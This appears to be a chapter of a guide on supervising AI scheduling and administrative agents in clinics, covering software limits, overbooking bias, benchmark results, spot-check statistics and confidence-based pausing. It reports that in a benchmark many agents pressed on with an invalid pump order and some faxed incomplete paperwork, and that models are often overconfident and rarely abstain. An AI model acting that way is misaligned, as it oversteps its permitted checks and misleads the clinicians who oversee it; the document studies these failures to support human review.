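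| Step | What the agent may do | Limit in the software | Typical error | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Book a free slot for a visit type that the patient or a clinician has chosen | Only slots that the calendar returns, up to the latest permitted date | Wrong day, clinician or site | Move the visit and tell the patient |
| Rescheduling | Move the patient's own visit within the same time limit | Old slot stays reserved until the patient has the new one | Patient loses the old slot and gets no new one | Restore the visit from the log |
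| Reminders | Send the date, time and place | Fixed template; contact details only from the record | Reminder for a visit that has moved | Send a second message |
| Registration | Record address, phone number and insurer | Write access to those fields only; no merging of records | Swapped digits, or a second record for the same person | Restore the old value; merge duplicates by hand |
| Insurance eligibility | Ask the insurer whether cover is active and store the reply | No power to cancel a visit or refuse one over cover | Query about a plan the patient has left | Repeat the query and correct the bill |
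| Directions and preparation | Send the clinic's own text for the booked test | No instructions of the agent's own | Text for a different test | Send the right text; rebook if it comes too late |

These limits belong in ordinary code, like the kidney specialists' fixed prohibitions. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental scheduling agent, CareConnect, that works this way. The model can act only through eight tools, such as searching for free slots or cancelling a visit, and the program checks each request before it reaches the calendar. Every slot has an identifier tied to one provider, so the agent cannot book one doctor's slot with another doctor. To move a visit, the agent must use an identifier from that patient's own list of appointments, and it can cancel one only after the patient explicitly confirms.

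Before the model receives a message, a separate filter searches it for phrases in English or Arabic that suggest an emergency or a request for medical advice. If it finds one, the patient gets a fixed reply and the model never runs. The filter is easy to audit because it treats the same words the same way every time. Like any keyword list, it can miss a symptom described in unusual words.

Code of this kind cannot catch a valid booking that the patient didn't want. Hasan and colleagues found that their agent had trouble with expressions such as "next Friday" when the patient used them on a Thursday. The code would accept either Friday, so the agent should read back the full date, such as "Friday 16 October", and wait for the patient to confirm it.

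Reminder calls also need a rule for answers that the software can't recognize. The automated calls in *Conversational artificial intelligence HeAlth supporT in Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management (CHAT-AF-S)*, a trial for people with a common heart rhythm disorder, rephrase the question and ask again, then move on after two attempts. For some questions, people can answer on the keypad instead. A clinic could copy this, but moving on is safe only if an unclear answer leaves the appointment unchanged.

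Registration forms often ask about allergies and medicines on the same page as the address. The agent can store the answers as the patient's own statement, but it should wait for a clinician before changing the allergy list in the record, because prescribing software relies on that list for its warnings.

CareConnect finds preparation instructions by searching a store of documents. The search found the right material 92.8% of the time when it returned five passages and 78.4% when it returned one. A clinic can avoid most of these failures by linking each test directly to its leaflet, so the agent doesn't have to search. If a question goes beyond the leaflet, such as whether a patient with diabetes should take her insulin before a fasting blood test, the agent should pass it to a nurse.

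### Medical decisions that look like scheduling

The agent may book any visit type a patient picks from a list, such as "yearly check" or "flu jab". If the patient instead writes that her hand keeps going numb, choosing the visit type is triage, so the agent sends the message to a clinician.

Cancellations are harder to recognise as medical. Suppose a patient has an appointment on Thursday because her last blood test was abnormal. She feels fine and texts the clinic to cancel. An agent following the ordinary rule would free the slot. She is entitled to cancel, but a clinician should know and may want to ring her first. The clinician who orders the follow-up can mark it as protected, and the software can then block the agent from cancelling it. The agent records the patient's request and passes it on, without having to interpret the blood test.

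Postponing appointments also involves medical judgment. If a doctor falls ill, somebody has to find new times for her twenty patients that day, and deciding who is seen first is a medical question. If every booking has a "see by" date, set by a written rule or a clinician, most of this rescheduling becomes administrative. The agent may move a visit to any time before that date. If nothing is free by then, it hands the case to a person.

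Another drawback of later slots is that patients may be more likely to miss them. In *Predictors of No-Show in Neurology Clinics*, 8% of patients missed visits booked seven days ahead or less, compared with 19% for visits booked sixty days ahead or more. People who wait two months may differ from those who wait a week, so the delay may not be the whole cause. But an agent that always offers the first convenient slot in a distant month may well add to the clinic's no-shows.

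Insurance work can also require clinical reasoning, especially when it goes beyond checking eligibility to prior authorisation. Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *HealthAdminBench*, wrote test tasks with practising healthcare administrators. They classed at least one step as clinical reasoning in 60% of the prior authorisation tasks and 72% of the tasks on appeals and denied claims. Written rules cover some of these steps, such as noticing that an authorisation has expired, but not others, such as working out a dose. An agent can collect the documents and fill in the patient's details, while a clinician approves any argument for the treatment.

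### Overbooking by predicted no-show

Many clinics give two patients the same time to make up for slots lost when patients don't turn up. Overbooking can improve access for everyone if the clinic sets it well, but *Health care overbooking cost minimization model* points out that queues and waits get longer if it doesn't.

Predictive overbooking uses machine learning to estimate each patient's chance of attending, then double-books those who seem most likely to miss their appointments. *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* explains why this is likely to produce racial disparity. If Black patients have a lower predicted chance of attending, the software puts more of them into shared slots, where one patient has to wait if both come. A Black patient who always keeps her appointments can therefore wait longer because other people missed theirs.

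Attendance does differ by race in some clinics. *Disparities in high risk prenatal care adherence along racial and ethnic lines* cites a study of 71,178 patients with neurology appointments, 16% of whom did not turn up. The odds of a no-show were 1.47 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. If 14% of White patients missed a visit, about 19% of Black patients would, so over 80% of each group would still attend.

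This modest difference can make some patients wait longer. Suppose two patients share a 20-minute slot and each has a 75% chance of coming. A patient who comes has a 75% chance of finding the other there, and half of those times she is seen second and waits 20 minutes. Her average extra wait is therefore 0.75 × 0.5 × 20, or 7.5 minutes. Patients with a slot to themselves don't have this extra wait. Removing race from the model's data might not help, because past missed visits, distance from the clinic and type of insurance can carry much of the same information.

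Overbooking based on predictions about individual patients also requires medical judgement about who can safely wait or manage with a hurried visit, so the agent should not do it. A clinic that needs to overbook can use its average no-show rate to decide how many slots to share, then assign those slots at random among patients whom a clinician considers able to wait. This fills the calendar a little less efficiently. Staff should also compare actual waiting times between groups every month or so, because a rule that seems fair can still leave some groups waiting longer.

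The same predictions can help if the clinic uses them to decide whom to call. In *Artificial intelligence machine learning-driven outpatient appointment management*, an interview study, one staff member reported fewer missed visits in the clinics where a colleague made confirmation calls. But the calls have to come early. The same person wanted them made a week ahead, and another said that by the time patients answered, it was almost too late to fill the slot. An agent could make these calls in bulk, and if a prediction was wrong, the patient would only get an unnecessary phone call.

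### How well agents do this work

Reports from live clinics mostly measure speed and volume. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained* reports that agents from the company Notable complete 40% of prior authorisations at MUSC Health in South Carolina without human involvement. The agents take about one minute to do a task that often took staff thirty. The system also sends reminders and notices about overdue care, and more than 2,000 mammograms have been scheduled and completed through it. The article gives no error rate and doesn't explain how the 40% was measured, so these are best treated as figures from a supplier and its customer.

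*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) describes a Florida practice with three neurologists that receives 400 to 500 calls a day. From March 2026, an agent from Freed AI answered every call, collected the caller's details and passed requests to the right inbox. The queue of unresolved messages fell from over 500 to under ten, and the share of requests resolved the same day rose from below 50% to above 90%.

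The study supports using an agent to answer the phone, but it provides little evidence about letting one book appointments, because the software had no connection to the scheduling system and staff made the bookings themselves. The three researchers come from the practice or share its name, and they report no error rate. They identified no missed emergencies, but they had no formal safety measures. The reported volumes are also puzzling, because the agent handled 5,484 encounters in 86 days, or about 64 a day, which is roughly a seventh of the calls it supposedly answered.

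Their review of 837 calls is more useful for planning. Appointments made up 45% of the calls and prescriptions 16%, while only 12 calls (1.4%) were urgent or clinical. Reviewers judged that an agent with access to all the clinic's systems could handle 60% to 70% of the appointment calls without a person. This is an expert estimate that nobody has tested.

Error rates therefore have to come from simulations. Hasan and colleagues tested CareConnect on 680 scenarios with invented patients. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It completed 90.6% of standard bookings and 88.5% of changes and cancellations. Of its 56 failures, 21 involved conflicting demands, such as a request for a particular doctor on a day when she had no free slots. In another 18, the agent lost track of what the patient had said earlier in a long conversation, and 11 came from ambiguous dates. It also failed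 6 of 150 safety scenarios, which covered emergencies and requests for medical advice.

An agent that gives up leaves the calendar unchanged, so not every failure is a wrong booking. Hasan and colleagues report that their checks caught all the faulty tool calls before they reached the database. They also claim that the agent does better than a human receptionist, who they say succeeds 85% of the time. That comparison is weak because they took the 85% figure from industry web pages, including those of companies that market AI receptionists.

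Agents do worse on longer administrative jobs. HealthAdminBench consists of 135 tasks in a simulated patient record, two insurers' websites and a fax system. Bedi and colleagues counted a task as complete only if the agent got every part right. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 36.3% of tasks. Another, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, got 82.8% of the parts right but completed 26.7% of the tasks.

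Most of this gap arises because the agent finishes a task only if it gets every part right. The tasks have 12.6 parts on average, and if each part had an independent 82.8% chance of success, the agent would finish only about 9% of them (0.828 to the power of 12.6). The real figure is higher because errors cluster in the difficult tasks. Similarly, a booking with five independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time would succeed about 95% of the time.

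Agents also tend to carry on when they should stop. *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) describes a task in which an order for a feeding pump is invalid because the evaluation in the patient's record is more than six months old. Many agents went ahead anyway, and some tried to fax the incomplete paperwork. A date check in ordinary code would have stopped them.

Newer models do better. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a leaderboard last updated in June, lists Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both at 51.9%. These figures come from Anthropic, which ran the test on its own version of the benchmark, used Opus 4.8 to grade some of the answers, and warns against comparing the results with the published ones. According to the leaderboard, some agents also score above 90% when their instructions spell out each step of the task. This is probably the most encouraging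 result for a clinic, because administrative steps are by definition ones it can write such instructions for. But someone has to write them for every task and keep them up to date.

*CHI-Bench* (2026) tests even longer jobs, of 60 to 80 steps, with a handbook of 1,279 documents to follow. The best of 30 agents completed 28% on a single attempt, according to a press release on the website of the Observer-Reporter (2026). When the testers ran the same case three times, no agent exceeded 20%, and the best system completed under 4% when it worked through 25 cases in one session (same release, carried by WBOC as *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*). A clinic should therefore start a fresh session for each patient, and shouldn't assume that an agent will handle a request well because it has done so before.

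Neither benchmark covers ordinary appointment booking, which is shorter and simpler. They are a reason to give an agent single steps, with a check after each, instead of a whole workflow. They also mean a clinic has to measure its agent's error rate rather than take it from a publication.

### How many bookings to check

Suppose an agent makes 2,000 bookings a week, counting changes and cancellations, and 1% of them are seriously wrong. That is 20 bad bookings. If staff pick one booking at random, the chance that it is fine is 0.99. The chance that two in a row are fine is 0.99 × 0.99, and for a sample of n bookings:

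chance of finding no error = 0.99ⁿ

For a sample of 100 bookings, the formula gives a 36.6% chance of missing every error. For 300, the chance is 4.9%. The exact chances are slightly lower, at 35.7% and 3.8%, because the formula allows the same booking to be picked more than once and staff never check a booking twice.

The clinic doesn't know the true error rate, so it needs to reason in the other direction. If staff check n bookings and find nothing wrong, how high could the rate still be? The usual convention is to take the rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

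(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p is about 3, and the upper 95% bound on p is about 3/n. After 100 checks with no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 300 it could be as high as about 1%.

| Bookings checked | Chance of finding nothing if 1% are wrong | Upper bound after a clean sample | Bad bookings a week at that bound | Staff time at two minutes each |
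|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 6% | 120 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 | 37% | 3% | 60 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 300 | 5% | 1% | 20 | 10 hours |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 12 | 16 hours 40 minutes |

A clinic that finds ten hours of checking a week too much can check 100 bookings a week and add up the results. If staff find no errors in three weeks, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, provided that nothing important has changed. The count starts again if the clinic gets a new model version or changes its booking rules.

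The bound also assumes that the checker notices every error. If she notices four out of five, 300 checks provide only as much evidence as 240 perfect ones, and the chance of finding no errors when the true error rate is 1% rises from 5% to 9%. The number n includes only bookings that somebody has checked, which may be far fewer than the agent has handled. The neurology practice's 5,484 encounters without a known missed emergency would give a bound of about 0.05% only if someone had reviewed every one.

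Software should draw the sample at random, because staff who choose for themselves tend to pick short conversations or whatever is at the top of the list. The formulas don't apply to samples chosen that way.

### Where to check more

Staff who check a purely random sample spend most of their time on bookings that are very likely fine. In the neurology practice, where 1.4% of calls were urgent, nearly one in four random samples of 100 calls would contain no urgent call. It makes sense to check more often where errors are more likely or do more harm.

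Cancellations qualify for staff checks because a patient whose follow-up is cancelled by mistake may hear nothing more and miss needed care, whereas a patient given the wrong date usually finds out. Messages that mention symptoms also qualify because the agent should have passed them to a clinician, and staff need to confirm that it did.

Interpreters can introduce additional errors into calls. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two programs that write clinical notes from recorded conversations, using simulated visits with 20 planted interpreter mistakes. The programs carried 11 and 12 of the mistakes into their notes, including 8 and 10 of the 10 that concerned something the patient had said. Scheduling agents may do better or worse, but they too have only the interpreter's version to work from.

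The table compares two ways to use 300 checks. The error counts are invented for illustration and add up to the same 20 bad bookings.

| Group | Actions a week | Seriously wrong | Random sample: checks | Errors found on average | Weighted sample: checks | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with symptoms | 50 | 4 | 7.5 | 0.60 | 50 | 4.00 |
| Interpreter calls | 100 | 5 | 15 | 0.75 | 60 | 3.00 |
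| Cancellations | 150 | 6 | 22.5 | 0.90 | 90 | 3.60 |
| All others | 1,700 | 5 | 255 | 0.75 | 100 | 0.29 |
| Total | 2,000 | 20 | 300 | 3.00 | 300 | 10.89 |

With the same effort, the weighted sample finds more than three times as many errors. But its raw error rate, 11 in 300, is far above the true 1%, so staff have to scale each group's result up to the size of the group before adding the results together. Checking only 100 of the 1,700 ordinary bookings also gives an imprecise estimate of their error rate in any one week. Even if staff find no errors, the upper bound is still 3%, or 51 bad bookings.

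The groups also have to be based on the original messages and call records. If the agent labels which messages mention a symptom, any it misses end up among the ordinary bookings, which staff rarely check. A simple keyword search of the patients' own words is better, and it doesn't matter much if it picks up a few harmless messages.

A second AI model could read all 2,000 bookings each week and suggest which ones staff should check first, but it is too unreliable to replace their checks. Bedi and colleagues used a model to grade part of their benchmark, and it agreed with human judgement in 93.3% of 60 test cases. At that rate, model and human would disagree on about 130 of the 2,000 bookings. The second model may also misread "next Friday" in the same way as the first, so staff should still check a random sample of ordinary bookings.

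### Who checks, and against what

The checker should be an experienced scheduler who did not set up the agent. She works from the clinic's written booking rules and the patient's original message or recording. Ideally, she decides what the booking should have been before looking at the agent's booking, because it is easy to justify a booking she has already seen. A nurse checks messages that mention symptoms, because schedulers cannot judge whether the agent was right to treat them as routine.

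An agent can make the right booking in the wrong way. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that help patients obtain care, separates failing to get a patient a walker from getting it by an invalid route, for instance without her permission. A scheduler who checks only the calendar would miss the second kind of failure, so she also needs the log, which shows whether the agent confirmed the caller's identity and whether the patient agreed to the change.

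The clinic has to define a serious error before the checks begin, or people will argue over each case. A reasonable list would include a visit after its "see by" date, an action on the wrong patient's record, a cancellation nobody asked for and a symptom that never reached a clinician. Minor errors, such as wrong parking instructions, belong in a separate count. For doubtful cases, the clinic can use the method Espinosa and colleagues used to classify calls, in which two people reviewed each call independently and a senior colleague settled disagreements.

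The timing of spot checks matters as much as the number. Sixty checks a day work better than 300 on Friday afternoon, when staff would find Tuesday's mistakes only after the affected patients' appointments. Staff should check bookings for the next day or two first.

### When the agent goes back to full review

The clinic should decide in advance what triggers full review, in which staff approve every booking before it takes effect. Otherwise, a manager who has just saved eight hours of work a day will be inclined to call the first bad result a fluke.

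For ordinary bookings, a clinic could reasonably halt the agent after two serious errors in 300 checks, which take three weeks at 100 a week. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would reach that threshold by chance less than 4% of the time, compared with 80% for an agent with a 1% rate. A stricter clinic could halt the agent after a single error. It would then catch a 1% error rate 95% of the time, but it would also halt a good agent with a 0.1% rate in about a quarter of three-week periods.

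The riskier groups need a lower threshold for returning to full review. After one serious error among the cancellations, staff can go back to reviewing all of them, which takes little time because there are only about 30 a day. Certain kinds of error should return a group to full review however staff learn of them, even through a patient's complaint. These include cancelling a follow-up after an abnormal result, booking an appointment without flagging a symptom the patient mentioned, and disclosing one patient's details to another.

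Once someone has found and fixed the cause, staff approve each of the agent's bookings until they have seen 300 in a row without a serious error. That brings the upper bound on the rate of serious errors down to 1%, and staff can return to spot checks. At 2,000 bookings a week, 300 bookings take less than one working day. Utah's test of prescription renewals, a much riskier step, also moves in phases from full review to sampling.

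When a checker finds a serious error, staff have to look for others with the same cause, because fixing the agent does not correct the bookings it has already made. The spot check usually misses most of these errors. Its purpose is to estimate the error rate, and a random sample of 300 contains on average only 3 of the 20 bad bookings. If the agent has been choosing the wrong Friday since an update on Monday, staff search the log for every request since Monday that names a day without a date. They start with the earliest appointments and ring the patients, because a second automated message would add to the confusion. If a visit has already missed its "see by" date, a clinician decides how soon the patient needs to come in. Staff can do this only if the log records the patient's words, the previous state of the calendar and the version of the agent.

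### Where sampling fails

Random sampling works for errors that are frequent and can be fixed with a phone call, like the wrong Friday, but not for rare errors that do lasting harm. Suppose the agent makes a grave mistake once in 10,000 actions, or about once every five weeks. If staff check a random 300 of its 2,000 actions each week, they have a 15% chance of catching any particular mistake. They would find one about every 33 weeks, after missing five or six others. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would need to make 30,000 checks without finding such a mistake, which would take nearly two years.

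Checking a larger sample of bookings is little help when a single mistake could seriously harm a patient, since even checking half of them would miss about half of the mistakes. The clinic instead has to use software to block the agent from taking the action, or have a person approve every instance beforehand. This is usually practical because such actions are uncommon. Few patients ask to cancel a scan for suspected cancer, for example, so a nurse can call each of them before the slot goes to someone else.

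## When an uncertain agent should pause, and how

The clinic has to decide in advance how uncertain an agent must be to justify a pause. Someone also has to handle the cases the agent holds.

### What a pause costs and what it saves

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, H the cost of the error, and R the cost of having a person review the case first. If the agent acts, the average cost is p × H. If it pauses, the cost is R, whether the action was right or wrong. Pausing is therefore cheaper when:

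p × H > R, or p > R/H

H and R must be in the same unit, and minutes of work are convenient for administrative steps. Suppose the agent is about to choose a visit type. A scheduler needs 3 minutes to check the choice (R), and a wrong choice adds about 60 minutes of work through phone calls, a wasted appointment and a second visit (H). R/H is 3/60, so the agent should pause when the chance of an error is above 5%.

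R also includes time lost to delay. If the patient rings to ask what happened to her booking and the call takes another 3 minutes, R doubles and the threshold rises to 10%. Checking the date with the patient by reading back "Friday 16 October" takes only about six seconds (0.1 minutes), so it is worth doing whenever the chance of a wrong date exceeds about 0.2%.

The formula is correct only if the reviewer corrects every error. If she corrects only a share q of them, the threshold becomes R/(q × H). If q is 80%, the 5% threshold rises to 6.25%, which makes little practical difference.

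The calculation changes much more when an error could harm a patient. Suppose the agent is about to treat a message as routine, and the clinic considers missing an urgent case as bad as losing 10,000 minutes of staff time, about a month of one person's work. The threshold is then 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Most people would consider a missed heart attack far worse than that, which would lower the threshold further.

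Confirming an error rate as low as 0.03% takes about 10,000 cases without an error, by the 3/n rule from the spot checks. A clinic that receives 50 messages a week mentioning symptoms would need almost four years to collect that many, without changing the model in that time. The clinic can calculate a threshold, but it cannot show that an agent meets it. A nurse can read all 50 messages in two and a half hours a week, so some steps get a mandatory stop instead of a threshold.

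### Calibration

The rule requires p for the particular case, so the agent's average error rate is not enough. The usual estimate comes from the agent's confidence, so 97% confidence in an action gives a p of 3%. This works only if the agent is well calibrated, which means that its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 95% of the actions it is 95% confident in should be right.

A clinic can test the agent's calibration by grouping the bookings it spot-checks according to how confident the agent was in each one.

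| Agent's confidence | Bookings checked | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 200 | 196 | 98% | 1 point |
| 90% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 5 points |
| 70% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 25 points |

Researchers often summarise such results with the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by group size. Here it is (200 × 1 + 80 × 5 + 20 × 25) / 300, or about 3.7 percentage points.

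The agent is overconfident in every group, but the 5% threshold still works. The agent books the first 200 and pauses on the other 100. Review takes 300 minutes, and the four errors that get through take up another 240, for a total of 540. With no pauses, the 27 errors would take up 1,620 minutes. Reviewing every booking would take 900. The figures need to be right near the threshold, but the large gap in the bottom group does no harm because the agent pauses on those bookings anyway.

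An agent's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for deciding when to pause. If an agent gets 90% of bookings right and gives each one 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't separate good bookings from bad ones. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) reports this problem with hard questions about medical images. Models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, whichever method the researchers used to improve it.

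### How well confidence tracks accuracy in medicine

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five language models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. The last column of the table, derived from their results, gives the share of its errors that each model would still make if it paused whenever its confidence was below 80%.

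| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Wrong with high confidence (share of all answers) | Share of errors that would get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 3.4% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 18.0% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 24.8% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 22.2% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.8% | 99% |

Pausing below 80% confidence would have stopped four-fifths of the errors made by GPT-5, a 2025 model and the newest in the test. It would probably also have held back many correct answers, since GPT-5's average confidence was only 81%. The same pause would have been almost useless with the four older or smaller models. A clinic therefore has to test calibration on the model its agent uses, and again after each update.

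The researchers also added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be missing. The models' confidence barely changed, which the researchers count as a failure. But the questions were as complete as before and the models answered them about as well, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

In a harder test, the right answer was replaced with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option in only 19.2% of cases and GPT-4o in 38.2%. The wording may partly explain the result, because the question still contained all the information and only the right option was missing. A booking agent can face the same situation when none of the clinic's visit types fits a request, so its menu should include "none of these, ask a person".

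There is some evidence that models hold back more safely when given an explicit option to abstain (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026, *Knowing When to Abstain*). In that study, larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement. Removing key details from the question raised the models' uncertainty much less than adding the option did, which gives clinics reason to doubt that an agent will notice missing information unaided.

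Average figures can also hide problems with particular patients. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical models that interpret images, concludes from earlier studies that models rarely abstain where it matters clinically. It adds that poor calibration on rarer conditions can make abstention harmful even when the overall calibration error looks small. A clinic should therefore calculate the gaps separately for groups such as patients who use an interpreter.

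### Ways to measure confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, as in the exam study. This works with any model, but the number may differ from the probabilities the model calculates internally when it chooses an answer. When the right answer was missing, Llama 3's stated confidence averaged 97%, while its internal probability averaged 28%. Some suppliers do not release these internal probabilities, so Machcha and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study.

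Another method is to run the same request several times and count how often the answers agree. If four of five runs choose "yearly check" and one chooses "new problem", the agent pauses. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) uses a more elaborate version that measures agreement between successive sets of instructions that the software has learned. As the researchers raised the required level of agreement, the recommendations became more accurate but covered fewer patients, and the rest could go to a specialist. Measuring agreement does not detect a mistake the model makes every time, such as misreading "next Friday" the same way in all five runs.

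Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a shortlist of plausible answers. The clinic collects cases with known answers and records the probability the model gave the right answer in each. It then finds the probability that the right answer met or exceeded in 90% of those cases, say 30%. For a new message, the shortlist includes every option with a probability of at least 30%. If "yearly check" has 92%, it is the only option on the shortlist and the agent books it. If "yearly check" has 55% and "new problem" has 38%, both are on the shortlist and the agent pauses.

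The right answer will be on about 90% of the shortlists, provided that new patients resemble the earlier ones. *OmniMed-Jev* notes that the guarantee weakens when they don't. The agent acts on the shortlists with a single option, but fewer than 90% of those may be right, because the guarantee covers all shortlists together. A clinic can demand more than 90%, but for an error rate of 0.03% it would need more than 3,000 cases with known answers just to set the level.

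A clinic can also have a second model check the first and have the agent pause when they disagree, but this could produce a lot of pauses. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave three recent models the same 50 invented patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence. In each of these 200 cases, a model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or defer to a clinician. The three models did not all make the same choice in 137 cases. Even the most similar pair, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra, disagreed in a third of cases. Two models would probably agree more often about a visit type, since choosing one is much easier than making a diagnosis from partial evidence. A clinic should still measure how often they agree before it relies on this method.

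For a first booking agent, checking whether repeated runs agree is probably the best place to start, because it needs no access to the model's internal figures and staff can easily understand it.

### Triggers that need no confidence score

Some reasons to pause don't depend on the agent's confidence, and ordinary code can check for most of them.

| Trigger | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
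| Missing data | A referral gives no date by which the clinic must see the patient | Pauses and names the missing item |
| Conflicting records | The calendar shows a visit that the patient's record lists as cancelled | Pauses and shows both entries |
| Identity mismatch | The name matches but the date of birth doesn't | Changes and discloses nothing |
| Unfamiliar kind of case | The patient writes in a language the clinic has never tested | Passes on the original message |
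| Request for a person | "Can I just talk to someone?" | Hands over without trying to change her mind |

Unfamiliar cases are the hardest to detect. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper on managing chronic disease, proposes sending patients with unusual combinations of illnesses to a clinician however confident the agent is, because it may be confident and wrong about a kind of patient it has never encountered. The paper suggests statistical methods to detect such patients. A booking agent can use a simpler rule and pause whenever the request type, language or patient group is not on a list of those the clinic has tested.

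They also want some decisions to go to a clinician because of the risk alone, such as starting a drug at a high dose or acting against a patient's recorded wishes. These are mandatory stops, though they use a different term.

### Ignorance and real clinical ambiguity

An agent can be uncertain because it lacks relevant data or experience (epistemic uncertainty) or because the question has no clear answer (aleatoric uncertainty). More data or training can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but an experienced doctor with the full record may still find two drugs equally reasonable.

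What the agent should do next depends on why it is uncertain. If one fact is missing and the patient knows it, the agent can ask her. If the agent has no experience with patients like this one, it should give the clinician the facts without a recommendation, because a recommendation would have little basis and the clinician might accept it anyway. If even experts would be unsure what to choose, the agent can save the clinician time by summarizing the options.

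Asking for more information doesn't always help. In Yang and Wu's experiment, the model Qwen 3.8 asked for more in half of the cases where it already had all the evidence. It made a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases when it could choose one extra item of information, compared with 57.1% when the item was random. Statistical tests of this difference were inconclusive, and the rate of correct diagnoses did not reliably improve. Extra information may therefore make a model more likely to decide without making it more accurate. A clinic can avoid this by listing the questions the agent may ask for each type of booking and limiting it to perhaps two before it hands over.

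LaRocco and colleagues tested the distinction in their survey of American prescribers. In one scenario, the agent was unsure because several drugs were defensible. In the other, it was unsure because its training data contained few patients like the one being treated. About 60% of respondents said the two scenarios required fundamentally different approaches, and another 10% saw minor differences.

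When several drugs were defensible, 71.0% of respondents wanted a summary of the options with the agent's confidence in each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's data. For the unfamiliar patient, 46.9% wanted only the data. Showing no recommendation in such cases is good protection against automation bias, but 36.9% still wanted to see the options.

### What prescribers expect of a pause, and whom they would blame

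The researchers also asked survey respondents whether agents that prescribe should hand a case to a clinician when their confidence falls below a threshold. Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without a calibrated mechanism of this kind. The researchers treat this as evidence that clinicians consider calibrated pausing necessary.

The result is hard to interpret because the answer options covered only how much the mechanism affected respondents' willingness to let AI prescribe. People who would refuse in any case had no way to say so. Most respondents opposed letting AI issue new prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off, so many of the 67.4% may oppose it with or without a threshold.

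Respondents also rated how safe two agents were compared with one that never escalates, on a scale where 3 meant about the same and 5 much better. The agent with calibrated confidence scored 3.71 and the one with uncalibrated confidence scored 2.06, so respondents considered an agent that escalates unreliably less safe than one that never escalates. This makes sense if staff watch less closely because they expect the agent to call for help, although some respondents may have just reacted to the word "uncalibrated".

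No single party won majority support to set the threshold. Regulators, independent clinical boards and bodies representing several interest groups received 59.5% combined, while AI companies received 5.3%. Under the R/H rule, the threshold depends on local conditions, such as how long a review takes and how soon a patient can get another appointment. The clinic is therefore better placed than a regulator or supplier to set the threshold for administrative steps.

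For the questions on liability, respondents imagined that a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the agent had prescribed. They rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5. In two scenarios, the agent acted without telling anyone how confident it was. In the other two, it reported its confidence and escalated the case, and a clinician agreed with the prescription and documented why.

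On average, respondents assigned more responsibility to the organisations than to the clinician and patient in all four scenarios. The difference was smallest when the agent had reported low confidence and the clinician had agreed anyway. When the agent had not escalated, respondents assigned the AI company 0.29 points more responsibility if the agent had been highly confident than if it had been unsure. When it had escalated, they assigned the clinician 0.16 points less if the agent had been highly confident. They always assigned the least to the patient, even though they knew she had consented to the use of AI.

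A pause therefore shifts some responsibility to the person who receives the case. Several respondents objected to this in their comments, and one wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." A clinic that sends paused cases to its nurses should give them time to review the cases and should state in writing what the nurses are responsible for.

Most respondents came from a single university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues expect some negative bias because the topic is polarising. They also did not test whether clinicians would accept the same responsibility when they have little time to get to know a case. The survey measures opinions about blame, which a court may not share, and provides no evidence that pausing prevents harm.

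### Agents that decide what to escalate

Other AI agents could decide which cases a person needs to see. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested a system with up to three levels of agents, which play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent rates the case's risk, states its confidence and says whether the case should go to the next level. A single agent's request starts an escalation, but the agents above may reject it. A final agent then weighs all the opinions, and the system can ask for a human reviewer.

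The researchers report that the system did better than other methods on four of five safety benchmarks. Removing the agents at the lowest level reduced safety most, and putting the most capable models there worked almost as well as using them at every level. This suggests that a clinic should not use the cheapest available model to read messages first. The Medical Triage benchmark measures whether answers fit a given ethical attribute, such as fairness, so the results are not evidence that the system can judge how urgently a patient needs care.

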